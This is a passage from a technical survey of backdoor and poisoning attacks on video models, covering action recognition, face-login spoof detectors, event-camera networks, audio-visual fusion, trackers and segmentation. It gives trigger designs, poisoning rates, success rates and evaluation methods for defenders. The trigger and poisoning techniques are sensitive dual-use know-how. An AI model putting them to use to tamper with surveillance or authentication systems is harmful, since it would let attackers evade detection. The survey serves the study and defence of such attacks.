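On UCF-101, the attack poisoned 30 of the 101 videos in the target class. Across ten target classes, the optimised trigger succeeded 70.2% to 91.3% of the time, while the fixed patch never exceeded 3.8%. Most of the gain came from the trigger, since it still succeeded 61.1% of the time without the added noise, whereas adding noise to videos with a fixed patch did not help. The effect of 30 poisoned videos therefore depends heavily on the trigger. The optimised trigger also improved attacks on photographs from VOC2012, which again suggests that the difficulty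 is not specific to video.

The attacker designs the trigger to fool a model trained on clean data, so it would probably fool some such models without any poisoning, as an adversarial example does. Zhao and colleagues do not state how often that happens, so readers cannot tell how much of the 82.2% comes from the backdoor. An evaluator who repeats the test should also apply the same trigger to a model trained on clean data and report both rates.

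A larger patch worked better, with an ASR of 61.2% for a square of 16 by 16 pixels and 93.7% for one of 28 by 28. The paper gives the smaller square as 0.005% of the image area, but 256 of 50,176 pixels is 0.5%, so the fraction 0.005 seems to have been misprinted as a percentage. The same error appears to affect the claim that the attack reached 68.1% with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, because 0.001% of a dataset this size would be less than one video, whereas 0.1% would be about ten.

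Poisoning more videos did not always help the attacker. The ASR stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned 20% to 70% of the target class, but fell sharply outside that range. It dropped to nearly zero when the attacker poisoned the whole class, which is surprising because every training video in the class then contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the trigger works by resembling the class's ordinary features, which a model can no longer learn once few clean examples remain. The model may then rely on something more noticeable than the trigger, possibly the added noise, which would be in every training video of the class but in none of the test videos. Whatever the cause, someone who tests a model's resistance only at a very high poisoning rate could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

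The attack was also weaker on optical flow. Zhao and colleagues stamped the trigger on the colour frames and then computed the flow from them. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was 68.5% on the colour network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% when they averaged the two. They had optimised the trigger for colour values, whereas flow records movement. Adding a flow network therefore offers some protection against a trigger designed for colour, though the attack still succeeded against the combined model more than half the time. An attacker who knew about the flow network could try to optimise the trigger for both, which this experiment did not test.

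### Why five other image attacks worked

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected that Zhao and colleagues had tested only visible patches with correct labels, and that their discouraging result had held back research on video backdoors. They applied each of five image attacks to every frame the model processed and relabeled the poisoned videos as the target class. They poisoned 10% of the training set and trained an I3D network on 32 frames per video.

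*Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later tested the same five kinds of trigger on a different network, SlowFast, with 20% of the training set poisoned. The table gives both sets of attack success rates.

| Change to every frame | Hammoud, UCF-101 | Hammoud, HMDB-51 | Li, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNet) | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
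| Second image blended in (Blend) | 99.3% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Altered image frequencies (FTrojan) | 99.3% | 97.5% | 83.4% |

In the first study, the attacks barely affected clean accuracy. On UCF-101, it was 93.95% without an attack and between 93.95% and 94.29% with one. Three of the attacks also succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on two other networks, SlowFast and TSM. In the second study, FTrojan lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 76.6%, which an operator might notice. The other four attacks lowered it by at most 2.5 percentage points.

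Hammoud and colleagues also made the triggers change from frame to frame, for example by moving the patch around. They conclude that this almost always improves both clean accuracy and the ASR, but their figures support only the claim about the ASR. Across five attacks and three datasets, changing triggers raised the ASR in 11 of 15 comparisons but lowered clean accuracy in eight. The differences were mostly small because the fixed triggers already worked so well. They also report success with motion blur, frame lag and sound as triggers.

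These results do not refute those of Zhao and colleagues, because the attackers in the three studies had different powers:

| | Zhao | Hammoud | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned videos | Correct | Changed | Changed |
| Who trains the model | User | Attacker | User |
| Poisoned share of all training videos | 0.3% | 10% | 20% |
| Poisoned share of videos with the target label | 30% | About 90% | About 95% |
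| ASR of a plain patch on UCF-101 | 1.1% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

UCF-101 has roughly 10,000 training videos in 101 classes, so poisoning 10% of the whole set adds about 1,000 relabelled videos to a class that has only about 100 of its own. About nine in ten videos in that class would then show the wrong action. The attacker doesn't need to hide this in the set-up used by Hammoud and colleagues, because the victim hands over the training and sees only the finished model. It would be hard to hide from a user who trains the model and looks at even a small sample of the data.

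Control over training does not seem to explain the high success rates. The attacker in the second study only added mislabelled videos and did not know the network's design, yet a plain patch still worked 98.6% of the time. Hammoud and colleagues trained on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. Running the training only let their attacker avoid inspection and know how the system processes video.

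That leaves the labels and the poisoning rate, which no experiment completely separates. They are linked on UCF-101 because a clean-label attacker can poison only videos that belong in the target class. Each class is about 1% of the dataset, so the poisoning rate can never reach 10%. The fixed patch did badly at every rate Zhao and colleagues tried within this limit, so correct labels are a serious obstacle to a simple trigger.

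The poisoning rate also matters, even with changed labels. Li and colleagues varied the rate for their trigger, a faint pattern spread across the whole video. The ASR exceeded 90% on two of the networks when 5% of the training set was poisoned. At 1%, it was around 80% on Res(2+1)D, and the other networks hardly learned the backdoor. None of these studies tested changed labels at 0.3%, the rate at which the fixed patch failed and the optimised trigger succeeded.

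Li and colleagues call the earlier clean-label attack impractical because its attacker needs the clean training set. This objection is fair when the attacker uploads videos to the web and hopes that a dataset will include them, but weaker when the training set is public, like UCF-101, or when the attacker works for a contractor. The attacker also has to know the network's architecture, although many developers use one of a few well-known designs.

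The most relevant results depend on what the attacker controls. For a contractor or dishonest client who controls both footage and labels, the rates near 100% are the better guide. The transport authority in the earlier example holds 38% of the training videos, so it could easily poison 10% of the joint dataset. For someone who can supply footage but cannot label it, the clean-label results fit better, and the threat depends on whether that person could compute an optimised trigger. An annotator who can change labels but cannot edit videos fits neither case and would have to rely on a natural trigger such as low light.

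All of these figures need further adjustment for surveillance models with a frozen feature extractor. The I3D figures come from networks that could adapt their filters to the trigger during training, which frozen filters cannot do. Zhao and colleagues also ran the closest test, attacking a recurrent network trained on top of a frozen image classifier. They report that the optimised trigger was again far more effective than the fixed patch. A frozen extractor should therefore not count as protection against an attacker who can obtain a copy of it, and popular extractors are public.

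### How often a model sees a short trigger

The attacks with success rates near 100% put the trigger in every frame that the model processed. An attacker may prefer a shorter trigger because people are less likely to notice it, but the model may then skip the frames that contain it.

Suppose a model picks 32 frames at random from a video of 300. A trigger that lasts one frame has a 32/300 chance of selection, or 10.7%. If the trigger lasts ten frames, the model sees at least one of them with probability

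$$1-\frac{\binom{290}{32}}{\binom{300}{32}}=1-\frac{268}{300}\cdot\frac{267}{299}\cdots\frac{259}{291}\approx 0.68$$

The fractions multiply the chances of missing the first trigger frame, then the second, and so on up to the tenth. The answer changes greatly if the model picks its frames in another way:

| How the model picks 32 of 300 frames | Sees a one-frame trigger | Sees a trigger lasting ten frames in a row |
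|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 68% |
| Evenly spaced | 10.7% if the attacker cannot predict the frames, 100% if they can | 100% |
| 32 frames in a row from a random start | 11.9% | 15% |

If 32 evenly spaced frames are sampled from a 300-frame video, they are nine or ten frames apart, so a trigger covering ten consecutive frames always includes at least one of them. If the 32 frames are consecutive instead, the clip usually contains either most of the trigger or none of it. The clip can start at 269 different frames, and 41 of those starting points make it overlap the trigger, assuming the trigger is not close to either end of the video.

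If a system always samples the same evenly spaced frames, an attacker who knows which ones can put a one-frame trigger in one of them. Zhao and colleagues' recurrent network, for example, kept one frame in every five. Starting the count at a random frame removes the attacker's advantage, but the model still always sees any trigger that lasts five frames or more, so this protects only against the shortest triggers.

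A system that averages over several clips is more likely to sample part of the trigger, but averaging also dilutes the trigger's effect. If each clip is 32 consecutive frames chosen independently at random, the chance that at least one overlaps the ten-frame trigger rises from 15% with one clip to about 81% with ten, but the trigger will usually affect only one or two of the ten.

Hammoud and colleagues tested how the number of trigger frames reaching the model affects a backdoor. They trained versions of the network on clips with the trigger in 1, 8, 16 or all 32 frames, or in a random number of frames, and tested each version with 1, 8, 16 and 32 trigger frames. The backdoor worked best overall in the version trained with a single trigger frame. That version had learned to react even when sampling keeps only one poisoned frame, the least favourable case for the attack, and additional trigger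 frames did not prevent the reaction.

In this test, the researchers placed the trigger in frames that the model was certain to process, so the result leaves out the effect of frame sampling. It shows that one frame can be enough to activate a backdoor, but not that a one-frame trigger in a raw video would work often. If the model in the example drew one random set of 32 frames, such a trigger could cause a misclassification at most 10.7% of the time, however well the backdoor worked.

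An attacker who can submit a finished clip can avoid the problem. Hammoud and colleagues point out that whoever trained the model knows its settings and could submit a clip of exactly 32 frames, already cropped to the right size. An operator can prevent this by accepting only longer videos and choosing the frames itself. A person in front of a surveillance camera can't control the clip this way, because the camera records continuously and the operator's software decides where each clip begins.

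Sampling also interferes with the poisoning itself. Suppose the attacker gives a training video a one-frame trigger and a false label, and training samples a new random set of frames on each pass through the data. In about 89% of passes, the sample misses the trigger, so the model trains on an ordinary video with the wrong label. This teaches it nothing about the trigger and may lower its clean accuracy. Over ten passes, the trigger would never be sampled in about a third of the poisoned videos. An attacker who does not control training therefore has good reason to use longer triggers than the frame-count test suggests.

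None of this helps against a trigger that lasts for the whole video. Li and colleagues put their trigger into 32-frame clips and then kept only 16 frames of each. The attack success rate on one network, S3D, was 96.4%, compared with 96.9% with all 32 frames.

Cropping can also remove a trigger, particularly a patch near the edge of the picture. When Zhao and colleagues added random frame selection, cropping and rotation to training, the success rate of their corner patch fell from 82.2% to 56.3%. An attacker could place the patch nearer the centre, but more people would notice it there.

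Anomaly detectors that extract features from every segment of a video may not skip any frames, in which case a brief trigger always reaches the extractor. Operators should therefore check how their system selects frames before assuming that a short trigger will usually be skipped.

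## Triggers that lie in time, sound or ordinary scene conditions

A trigger that lasts for the whole video survives frame sampling, but a reviewer can easily spot a patch that appears in every frame. To make the trigger harder to spot, an attacker can change how the picture varies over time, add something to the soundtrack, or use a condition that people expect in ordinary footage, such as blur. The table sorts triggers by what a reviewer must inspect to notice them.

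| What the reviewer must inspect | Examples | Why a lighter check fails |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | Patch, overlaid image | Any frame shows the trigger |
| A sequence of frames | Flicker, altered timing | Each frame looks normal by itself |
| The soundtrack | Quiet tone, band of noise | The picture is unchanged |
| Recording conditions across many videos | Low light, blur, frame lag, compression glitches | The fault looks ordinary, and only its link with one label is suspicious |

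Frame lag is visible only across a sequence of frames, but it belongs in the last row because a reviewer who notices it will probably blame the network connection. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) uses the term "semantic" for triggers that a scene may already contain, such as a car in a rare colour, in which case the attacker doesn't need to modify the input.

### A change spread over many frames

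Li and colleagues built their faint trigger with a transform, which rewrites a series of brightness values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The attacker strengthens some of the waves and converts the result back into video. This example follows one pixel over eight frames, with invented brightness values on the usual 0–255 scale.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
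| Original brightness | 120 | 121 | 120 | 119 | 120 | 122 | 121 | 120 |
| Added wave | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| New brightness | 122 | 121 | 118 | 119 | 122 | 122 | 119 | 120 |

The strength of this wave in the series is the sum of the values in frames 1 and 5, minus the sum of those in frames 3 and 7, all divided by 4. It rises from −0.25 to 1.75, while the pixel's average brightness stays the same. A reviewer who saw only frame 3 would have no reason to suspect that the pixel's value had been changed from 120 to 118.

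The real attack applies the transform to height and width as well as time, and it changes thousands of waves at once:

$$\tilde v=\Pi\left(\sum_{n}\big(r_n+\delta\,\mathbf{1}[n\in I]\big)\,b_n\right)$$

Here $r_n$ is the strength of wave $b_n$ in the original video, $I$ is the set of waves the attacker chose, and $\delta$ is the amount added to each. $\Pi$ rounds the results and clips them to the range 0 to 255. Even in the most altered part of the picture, the reported difference amounts to a typical change of about two brightness levels. Li and colleagues judged visibility with formulas that compare pixels, which is weaker evidence than asking people to look for the trigger.

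The attacker poisoned 20% of the training set and changed the labels. The table gives clean accuracy without and with the attack, followed by the attack success rate (ASR). The third dataset contains clips of Greek Sign Language.

| Network | UCF-101 accuracy | ASR | HMDB-51 accuracy | ASR | Sign language accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5% → 81.0% | 97.9% | 60.6% → 59.8% | 97.6% | 95.3% → 89.6% | 99.9% |
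| Res(2+1)D | 77.4% → 69.9% | 99.4% | 53.6% → 53.0% | 99.6% | 95.6% → 91.1% | 100.0% |
| S3D | 90.6% → 90.3% | 96.9% | 69.3% → 67.5% | 90.4% | 95.4% → 93.8% | 100.0% |
| I3D | 89.0% → 87.5% | 97.3% | 66.6% → 59.0% | 85.0% | 94.2% → 92.2% | 99.5% |

The attack also worked 97.8% of the time on TimeSformer, a video transformer. In three of the twelve comparisons in the table, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points. An operator who knew how well an untampered model performs might notice such a drop.

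The trigger still worked on S3D when the model kept only 16 of 32 frames (96.36% ASR, 90.98% clean accuracy). This is not very surprising, because dropping every second frame of a regular wave usually leaves another regular wave. In the eight-frame example, frames 1, 3, 5 and 7 carry +2, −2, +2 and −2. The other four frames carry nothing, so keeping only those would remove the wave, but a trigger made of thousands of waves is unlikely to vanish completely. The test was also mild, because the attacker started from a short clip of known length, whereas a surveillance system might pick its frames from several minutes of video.

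The trained models also reacted to triggers they had never seen, which Li and colleagues call "collateral damage". They trained models on waves in one frequency band and tested them with waves in other bands. Lower-frequency waves activated the backdoor in all four networks. At higher frequencies the ASR declined, quickly for SlowFast and hardly at all for Res(2+1)D. The researchers suspect that the clipping step is the cause, because it slightly disturbs every other wave in the video. A model could learn to associate those disturbances with the target class. If so, a tester would not need to know the exact trigger, since a rough imitation might activate the backdoor.

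Collateral damage also raises doubts about how much the trigger depends on time. Li and colleagues argue that only a combination of faint patterns in consecutive frames activates the backdoor. But their version based on wavelets, which are short, local waves, worked 97.3% to 99.9% of the time on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, even though it changes at most ten of the 32 frames as the paper defines it. The trigger may therefore not need to span the whole clip to work, though spreading it out may help to hide it. Shuffling the frames of triggered clips would show whether their order matters. It is also unclear which time frequencies the main attack altered, because the paper numbers them above 32 and a 32-frame clip has only 32.

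### A flickering blue channel

An attacker who cannot change labels can also hide a trigger in time. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, attacked the rebroadcast detector used in face-recognition systems. This component classifies videos as "alive" or "rebroadcast" to stop someone from logging in as another person by holding a photo or video of them up to the camera. The attacker supplies training data and may alter some of the "alive" videos, but the system's owner checks the labels and runs the training.

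The trigger makes the blue part of the whole picture flicker, because human eyes are less sensitive to blue than to red or green. In frame $j$, the attacker multiplies every blue value by

$$(1-\Delta)+\Delta\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ sets the strength of the flicker and $T$ is the number of frames in one cycle. With $\Delta=0.2$ and $T=4$, for example, the multipliers are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and then they repeat. Cropping does not remove the flicker, since it affects the whole picture.

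An earlier trigger of this type varied the overall brightness. With correct labels, it worked only if the attacker poisoned more than half of the "alive" videos and made the flicker very visible. Guo and colleagues improved on this by having the attacker train a substitute detector on the same data and poison the "alive" videos that are hardest for it to recognise. As in other clean-label attacks, harder videos make the victim's model rely on the trigger. In some tests the attacker also added faint noise to make the videos even harder to recognise. The attacker can also use a barely visible flicker in the training data and one about four times as strong when logging in.

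The table gives the ASR on a recurrent network. The training set had 410 "alive" and 1,200 "rebroadcast" videos.

| Videos poisoned, and flicker at login | 10% of "alive" class | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, strong flicker | 5.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 27.2% |
| Hardest videos, weak flicker | 2.2% | 16.6% | 52.4% | 74.8% | 92.8% |
| Hardest videos, strong flicker | 5.2% | 48.2% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 100% |
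| Hardest videos with added noise, strong flicker | 5.7% | 25.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

Poisoning 30% of the "alive" class alters 123 videos, or about 8% of the training set. Poisoning the same share of one class with a fixed patch failed on UCF-101, but that dataset has 101 classes rather than this detector's two. The result supports the suspicion that clean-label attacks are more dangerous to two-class systems, including many anomaly detectors.

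On an I3D network, even random choice achieved a 91.6% attack success rate with 30% of the class poisoned and a strong flicker. Guo and colleagues suggest that 3D networks may be easier to attack than recurrent ones, but the two networks also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Accuracy on I3D fell from 99% to as low as 93.2%, a drop slightly larger than the 5-point limit the paper claims.

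Face recognition, the next step, remained 100% accurate despite the flicker, but this was an easy test because the training and test images came from the same videos. The attack may fail on systems that skip frames. In the experiments, the flicker alternated from one frame to the next and the detector processed 50 consecutive frames. A system that kept only every second frame would receive a constant tint instead of a flicker. Guo and colleagues propose producing the flicker with real lighting, but they did not test this.

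### Moving events in time

*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied a trigger that consists only of timing. It used data from event cameras, in which each pixel records when it becomes brighter or darker, instead of the camera recording frames. The attacker changes the times of these events but keeps the number of brightening and darkening events at every pixel, so adding up a recording over time gives exactly the same picture with and without the trigger.

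The attacked models were spiking neural networks, whose units accumulate input and fire when the total reaches a threshold. In many of these networks, the total leaks away between steps. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and loses half its total at each step. Two inputs of 0.6 at the same step add up to 1.2, so the unit fires. If the second input comes three steps later, the first has shrunk to 0.075 and the total reaches only 0.675, so the unit does not fire. Some of the tested networks had units that do not leak, but timing can still affect them because a unit that fires loses any input above the threshold.

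The researchers tried three changes to the timing: squeezing all events into a single short burst, moving them towards the start of the recording, and shifting the whole recording by a fixed amount, with events that ran off the end reappearing at the start. The poisoned recordings kept their correct labels. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class on two datasets and 50% on DVS-Gesture, the smallest of the three.

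| Dataset and network | ASR: burst | ASR: moved to start | ASR: shifted | Clean accuracy, untampered → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits), convolutional | 100% | 69% | 22% | 99% → 99% |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 100% | 99% | 0% | 99% → 97–98% |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 84% | 73% | 2% | 78% → 77% |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 100% | 53% | 3% | 93% → 67–70% |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects), convolutional | 78% | 100% | 5% | 62% → 54–55% |
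| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 63% | 100% | 4% | 60% → 46–49% |

The plain shift was almost always the weakest trigger and never exceeded 22%. It leaves most intervals between events unchanged, so the units receive much the same combinations of inputs, only earlier or later. Half of the attacks in the table also reduce accuracy by 7 to 26 percentage points, which would alert most operators.

The number of poisoned recordings needed varied widely across datasets. Nine were enough for an attack success rate of 84% on CIFAR10-DVS but only 16% on DVS-Gesture. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a number that is safe for one dataset is safe for another.

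None of these figures applies directly to ordinary cameras. The closest counterpart would be a video that speeds up or slows down in a fixed pattern. A plain time shift would probably do little in ordinary video as well, because developers often train video models on clips with random starting points, which teaches them to ignore such shifts. A reviewer who watched the full sequence of events could also have seen the trigger, because the change made individual time steps look very different.

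### Sound, and how models combine it with pictures

Audio models commonly turn a soundtrack into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. Hammoud and colleagues attacked such a model on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action clips in which the sound helps to identify the action. They used two triggers, a quiet steady tone and a narrow band of high-pitched noise, and poisoned 10% of the training set, changing the labels of the poisoned clips. The tone had an ASR of 96.4% and the noise 96.0%. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points from an already low 49.2%.

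Hammoud and colleagues describe both triggers as inaudible, but both lie well within the range of human hearing. The paper's evidence is that the spectrograms look normal, and a listening test would be more convincing.

Many systems use pictures and sound together, and how they combine the two affects the attack. In early fusion, one network extracts features from the pictures and another from the sound, and a single classifier processes both sets. In late fusion, each network scores the classes separately, and the system adds the scores. The researchers tested eight picture triggers and two sound triggers in both arrangements. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR).

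| What the attacker poisoned | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 98.2–99.8% | 63.4–75.1% |
| Sound only | 92.2–93.7% | 71.0–77.9% |
| Both | 99.8–100% | 99.3–100% |

With a patch in the pictures and clean sound, the ASR was 99.3% under early fusion and 67.0% under late fusion. This is probably because a joint classifier can learn to classify a video from the trigger alone, while under late fusion the clean audio network still adds its own scores. Suppose the poisoned picture network gives the attacker's class 9 points and the true class 2, while the audio network gives them 0 and 5. The attacker's class wins by 9 to 7. If the audio network were more confident and gave the true class 8 points, the true class would win by 10 to 9.

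Adding the audio network reduced the ASR by about a third, even though that network alone was right only half the time, so a better one might reduce it further. Averaging in an optical-flow network also weakened the attack of Zhao and colleagues without stopping it. Late fusion helps only if the attacker has not tampered with both networks. It also lowered clean accuracy in these tests, from 84.7% to 80.3% for untampered models.

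The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes a later attack of this kind on audio-visual speech recognition and visual question answering. The attackers used a substitute model to find the most influential training examples and poisoned only those, much as Guo and colleagues selected the hardest videos.

### Lag, glitches and blur

Hammoud and colleagues also tested three triggers that occur as faults in ordinary footage: frame lag, compression glitches and motion blur. The poisoning rate was again 10%, with changed labels. Across UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, the ASR on an I3D network ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. On UCF-101, the ASR was also at least 98.0% on SlowFast and TSM. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points.

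These triggers look natural, but the researchers added them with software, in the same way each time, so it is less certain that real blur or a real connection fault would activate the backdoor. The high clean accuracy is another reason for doubt. Ordinary test videos must include some with moving cameras or heavy compression, and if those had often activated the backdoor, clean accuracy should have fallen further. Either such faults were rare in the test sets, or the models had learned the particular look of the artificial ones.

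An attacker who wants the backdoor to work without any further action needs it to respond to real conditions, such as low light in surveillance footage. An attacker who edits the input needs only an artificial fault, such as blur. The main advantage of blur over a patch for this attacker is that a reviewer is less likely to suspect it. Some automatic defences also miss these faults more often than they miss patches.

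An evaluator should therefore test natural triggers both with faults added by software and with footage that has real faults. If the added faults activate the backdoor much more often, the model has probably learned something specific to the software.

### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

Blur can also cause an untampered model to fail. If a detector misses 45% of assaults in blurred footage, somebody may have planted a backdoor, or the blur may hide the punches. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clean models widely contain "natural backdoors", patterns that work as triggers although nobody planted them, so a working trigger doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model.

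As with low light, the base miss rate helps to separate the two explanations. The untampered reference model that supplies it should have the same design as the suspect model and training data that the suspected attacker could not have altered. The figure of interest is the difference

$$P(\text{suspect model outputs } t\mid \text{trigger})-P(\text{reference model outputs } t\mid \text{trigger})$$

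where $t$ is the attacker's chosen output and none of the videos really belongs to that class. If the reference model misses 40% of the blurred assaults, only 5 of the 45 percentage points need another explanation, and blur is mainly an ordinary weakness. If it misses 14%, the unexplained part is 31 points. The evaluator should also compare the two models on clear footage, in case the suspect model is simply worse at everything.

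Riaño and colleagues compared how often three triggers produced the target class in one of their networks, with and without poisoning. The burst never produced it on an untampered model but always did after poisoning. The rate rose from 0.5% to 69% for moving events to the start, and from 1.2% to 22% for the shift. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the poisoned training, even for the weak shift.

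Hammoud and colleagues give no such rates for blur, lag or glitches. The missing correction is probably small, because their datasets have dozens of classes and an untampered model confused by blur would usually spread its mistakes over many of them. But an untampered detector with only two classes labels every assault it misses as "normal", which is the result the attacker wants.

The rebroadcast detector also has two classes, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often the strong flicker fools an untampered one. For the recurrent network, the tests with 10% of the class poisoned are a rough substitute. The strong flicker succeeded only about 5% of the time in those tests, so the flicker alone did little. The I3D tests started at 30% poisoning, so it is unknown how much of their high success rates comes from the flicker alone.

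A large difference from the reference model still does not prove that anybody intended it. Suppose one agency's cameras recorded very few assaults in fog. A model trained on that footage might learn to treat fog as a sign of normal activity, much as it would if somebody had relabelled foggy assaults as normal. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender knows or assumes something about the structure of the training data. An investigator would have to look outside the model, for example at the original footage and records of who changed which labels.

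The comparison also requires the tester to have a trigger to test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can activate, in models that look exactly like honestly trained ones. A tester without the key would not know what to put in the triggered videos. Natural triggers are easier to check because an evaluator can list the likely ones, such as fog, blur, lag and darkness, and try each. They are also easier to exploit, since anyone who commits an assault in the right conditions benefits from the backdoor, even without knowing it exists.

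## Tracking, segmentation, video generation and video-language models

Most of the attacks described so far make a classifier choose the wrong label, so success can be measured by counting how often this happens. Other video models return a box around a moving object, an outline, a new video or a written summary. Researchers who attack these models have to define success themselves, so a 90% success rate may mean quite different things on different tasks.

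| System | Attacker's access | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracker | All of training | Small black-and-white square | Loses the object | Fall in overlap with the true box |
| Segmentation model | All of fine-tuning | Patch, faint overlay or everyday object | Returns an empty outline | Share of frames with an empty outline |
| Text-to-video generator | All of fine-tuning | Marker in the written prompt | Adds hidden content | Share of videos in which viewers find the content |
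| Driving world model | Part of the fine-tuning data | Delivery rider in yellow | Predicts a road without the rider | Share of clips with the rider missing, and with an unsafe action |
| Interactive video generator | All of fine-tuning | Sequence of camera movements | Freezes the video | Share of videos that barely change after the trigger |

### Losing a tracked object

A tracker follows one object through a video after someone marks it in the first frame. The common "Siamese" design keeps a crop of the marked object as a template. It passes the template and part of each later frame through the same network, then finds where their features match best. The template usually stays the same for the rest of the video, so one bad template can disrupt tracking in every later frame. Frame sampling can't remove a trigger from the first frame, because the tracker always uses that frame.

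Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) exploited this weakness in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*. Their attacker trains the tracker, then publishes it or gives it to a customer. They first tried the tracking equivalent of relabelling, swapping the labels that mark which candidate boxes contain the object. This worked on SiamFC but barely on the newer SiamFC++, which produced almost the same features for a frame with and without the trigger.

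Their second attack therefore works on the features directly. Training alternates between ordinary tracking on clean frames and increasing this distance:

$$\lVert b(x)-b(x')\rVert_1+\lVert b(z)-b(z')\rVert_1$$

Here $b$ is the network that computes the features, $x$ is the part of the frame being searched, $z$ is the template, and $x'$ and $z'$ are the same images with the trigger added. The attacker wants the tracker to look in any wrong place rather than a specific one, so the researchers measured the loss of accuracy instead of an attack success rate (ASR).

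The table gives their results on OTB100, a set of 100 videos. The scores are also called AUC, but in tracking AUC measures how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tracker | No trigger | Trigger in first frame only | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC, untampered | 58.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| SiamFC, backdoored | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| SiamRPN++, untampered | 63.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
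| SiamRPN++, backdoored | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| SiamFC++, untampered | 64.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| SiamFC++, backdoored | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |

The researchers also tested the untampered trackers on videos containing the trigger, a check that many studies of classifiers omit. The square alone lowered those trackers' scores by at most 5 points, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the damage. The attack also differs from the unlearnable noise described earlier, which made trackers fail on ordinary videos.

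The attack was harder to notice on some trackers than on others. Without the trigger, the backdoored SiamRPN++ scored 7.5 points below the untampered version on OTB100 and 13 points below it on GOT-10k. A customer with an untampered copy to compare would see the difference. The paper's title refers to a "few" frames, but OTB100 videos have between about 100 and 4,000 frames, so the first 10% ranges from about 10 frames to 400.

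Li and colleagues also printed the square, stuck it on a tablet computer and on a person, and filmed each with a phone. The backdoored tracker drew boxes that were much too small, and in the tablet video it ended up following the wrong object. These two videos show that a printed trigger can work, but the square was presumably visible throughout, so they do not show that a single brief appearance is enough outside the laboratory.

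Two kinds of defence had limited success against the SiamFC++ backdoor. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the frames left the tracker's precision (how well it locates the object's centre) below 40% on triggered videos, compared with 84% on clean ones. Fine-tuning on clean data helped more, but a gap of over 40 points remained. Surveillance operators could also periodically restart the tracker with a box from a separate detector. The study did not test this, but it should replace a corrupted template if the trigger is no longer in view.

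### Erasing an outlined object

A segmentation model such as SAM2 outlines an object throughout a video after the user clicks on it, draws a box around it or supplies its full outline in the first frame. Zhang and colleagues made such a model return an empty outline whenever the trigger was present, and counted each frame with a completely empty outline as a success.

Standard image attacks barely worked on DAVIS, a set of 150 videos. When the user clicked on the object, the attacked models produced empty outlines in 3.4% to 4.0% of frames, compared with 2.1% for an untampered model. When the user gave a box or a full outline instead, the attacks never succeeded.

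The researchers attribute the failure to the user's prompt, which tells the model where the object is and so gives it little reason during training to attend to a patch in the corner. To test this, they took pairs of frames, one with the trigger and one without, and calculated how training would adjust the image encoder, which turns frames into features, for each frame. They compared the directions of the two adjustments on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Under a standard patch attack, the average was between 0.26 and 0.29, so training adjusted the encoder in much the same way for both frames.

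Their own attack, BadVSFM, forces the encoder to separate them. Its first stage minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\lVert f(x)-f_0(x^{*})\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder under attack, $f_0$ is the encoder of an untampered model, $D_t$ holds the triggered frames and $D_c$ the clean ones. The first term pulls the features of every triggered frame towards those of one image $x^{*}$ that the attacker chose. The second keeps the features of clean frames where they were. In the second stage, the attacker trains the decoder, the part that draws the outline, to return nothing for triggered frames, whatever the prompt. The average comparison between the two adjustments fell to −0.21.

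The table gives results on DAVIS for a faint texture blended into one corner, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Outline quality is scored from 0 to 1.

| User's prompt | ASR, standard attack | ASR, BadVSFM | Outline quality without trigger, untampered → BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 3.4% | 95.3% | 0.526 → 0.411 |
| Box | 0% | 94.1% | 0.729 → 0.583 |
| Full outline | 0% | 66.1% | 0.740 → 0.643 |

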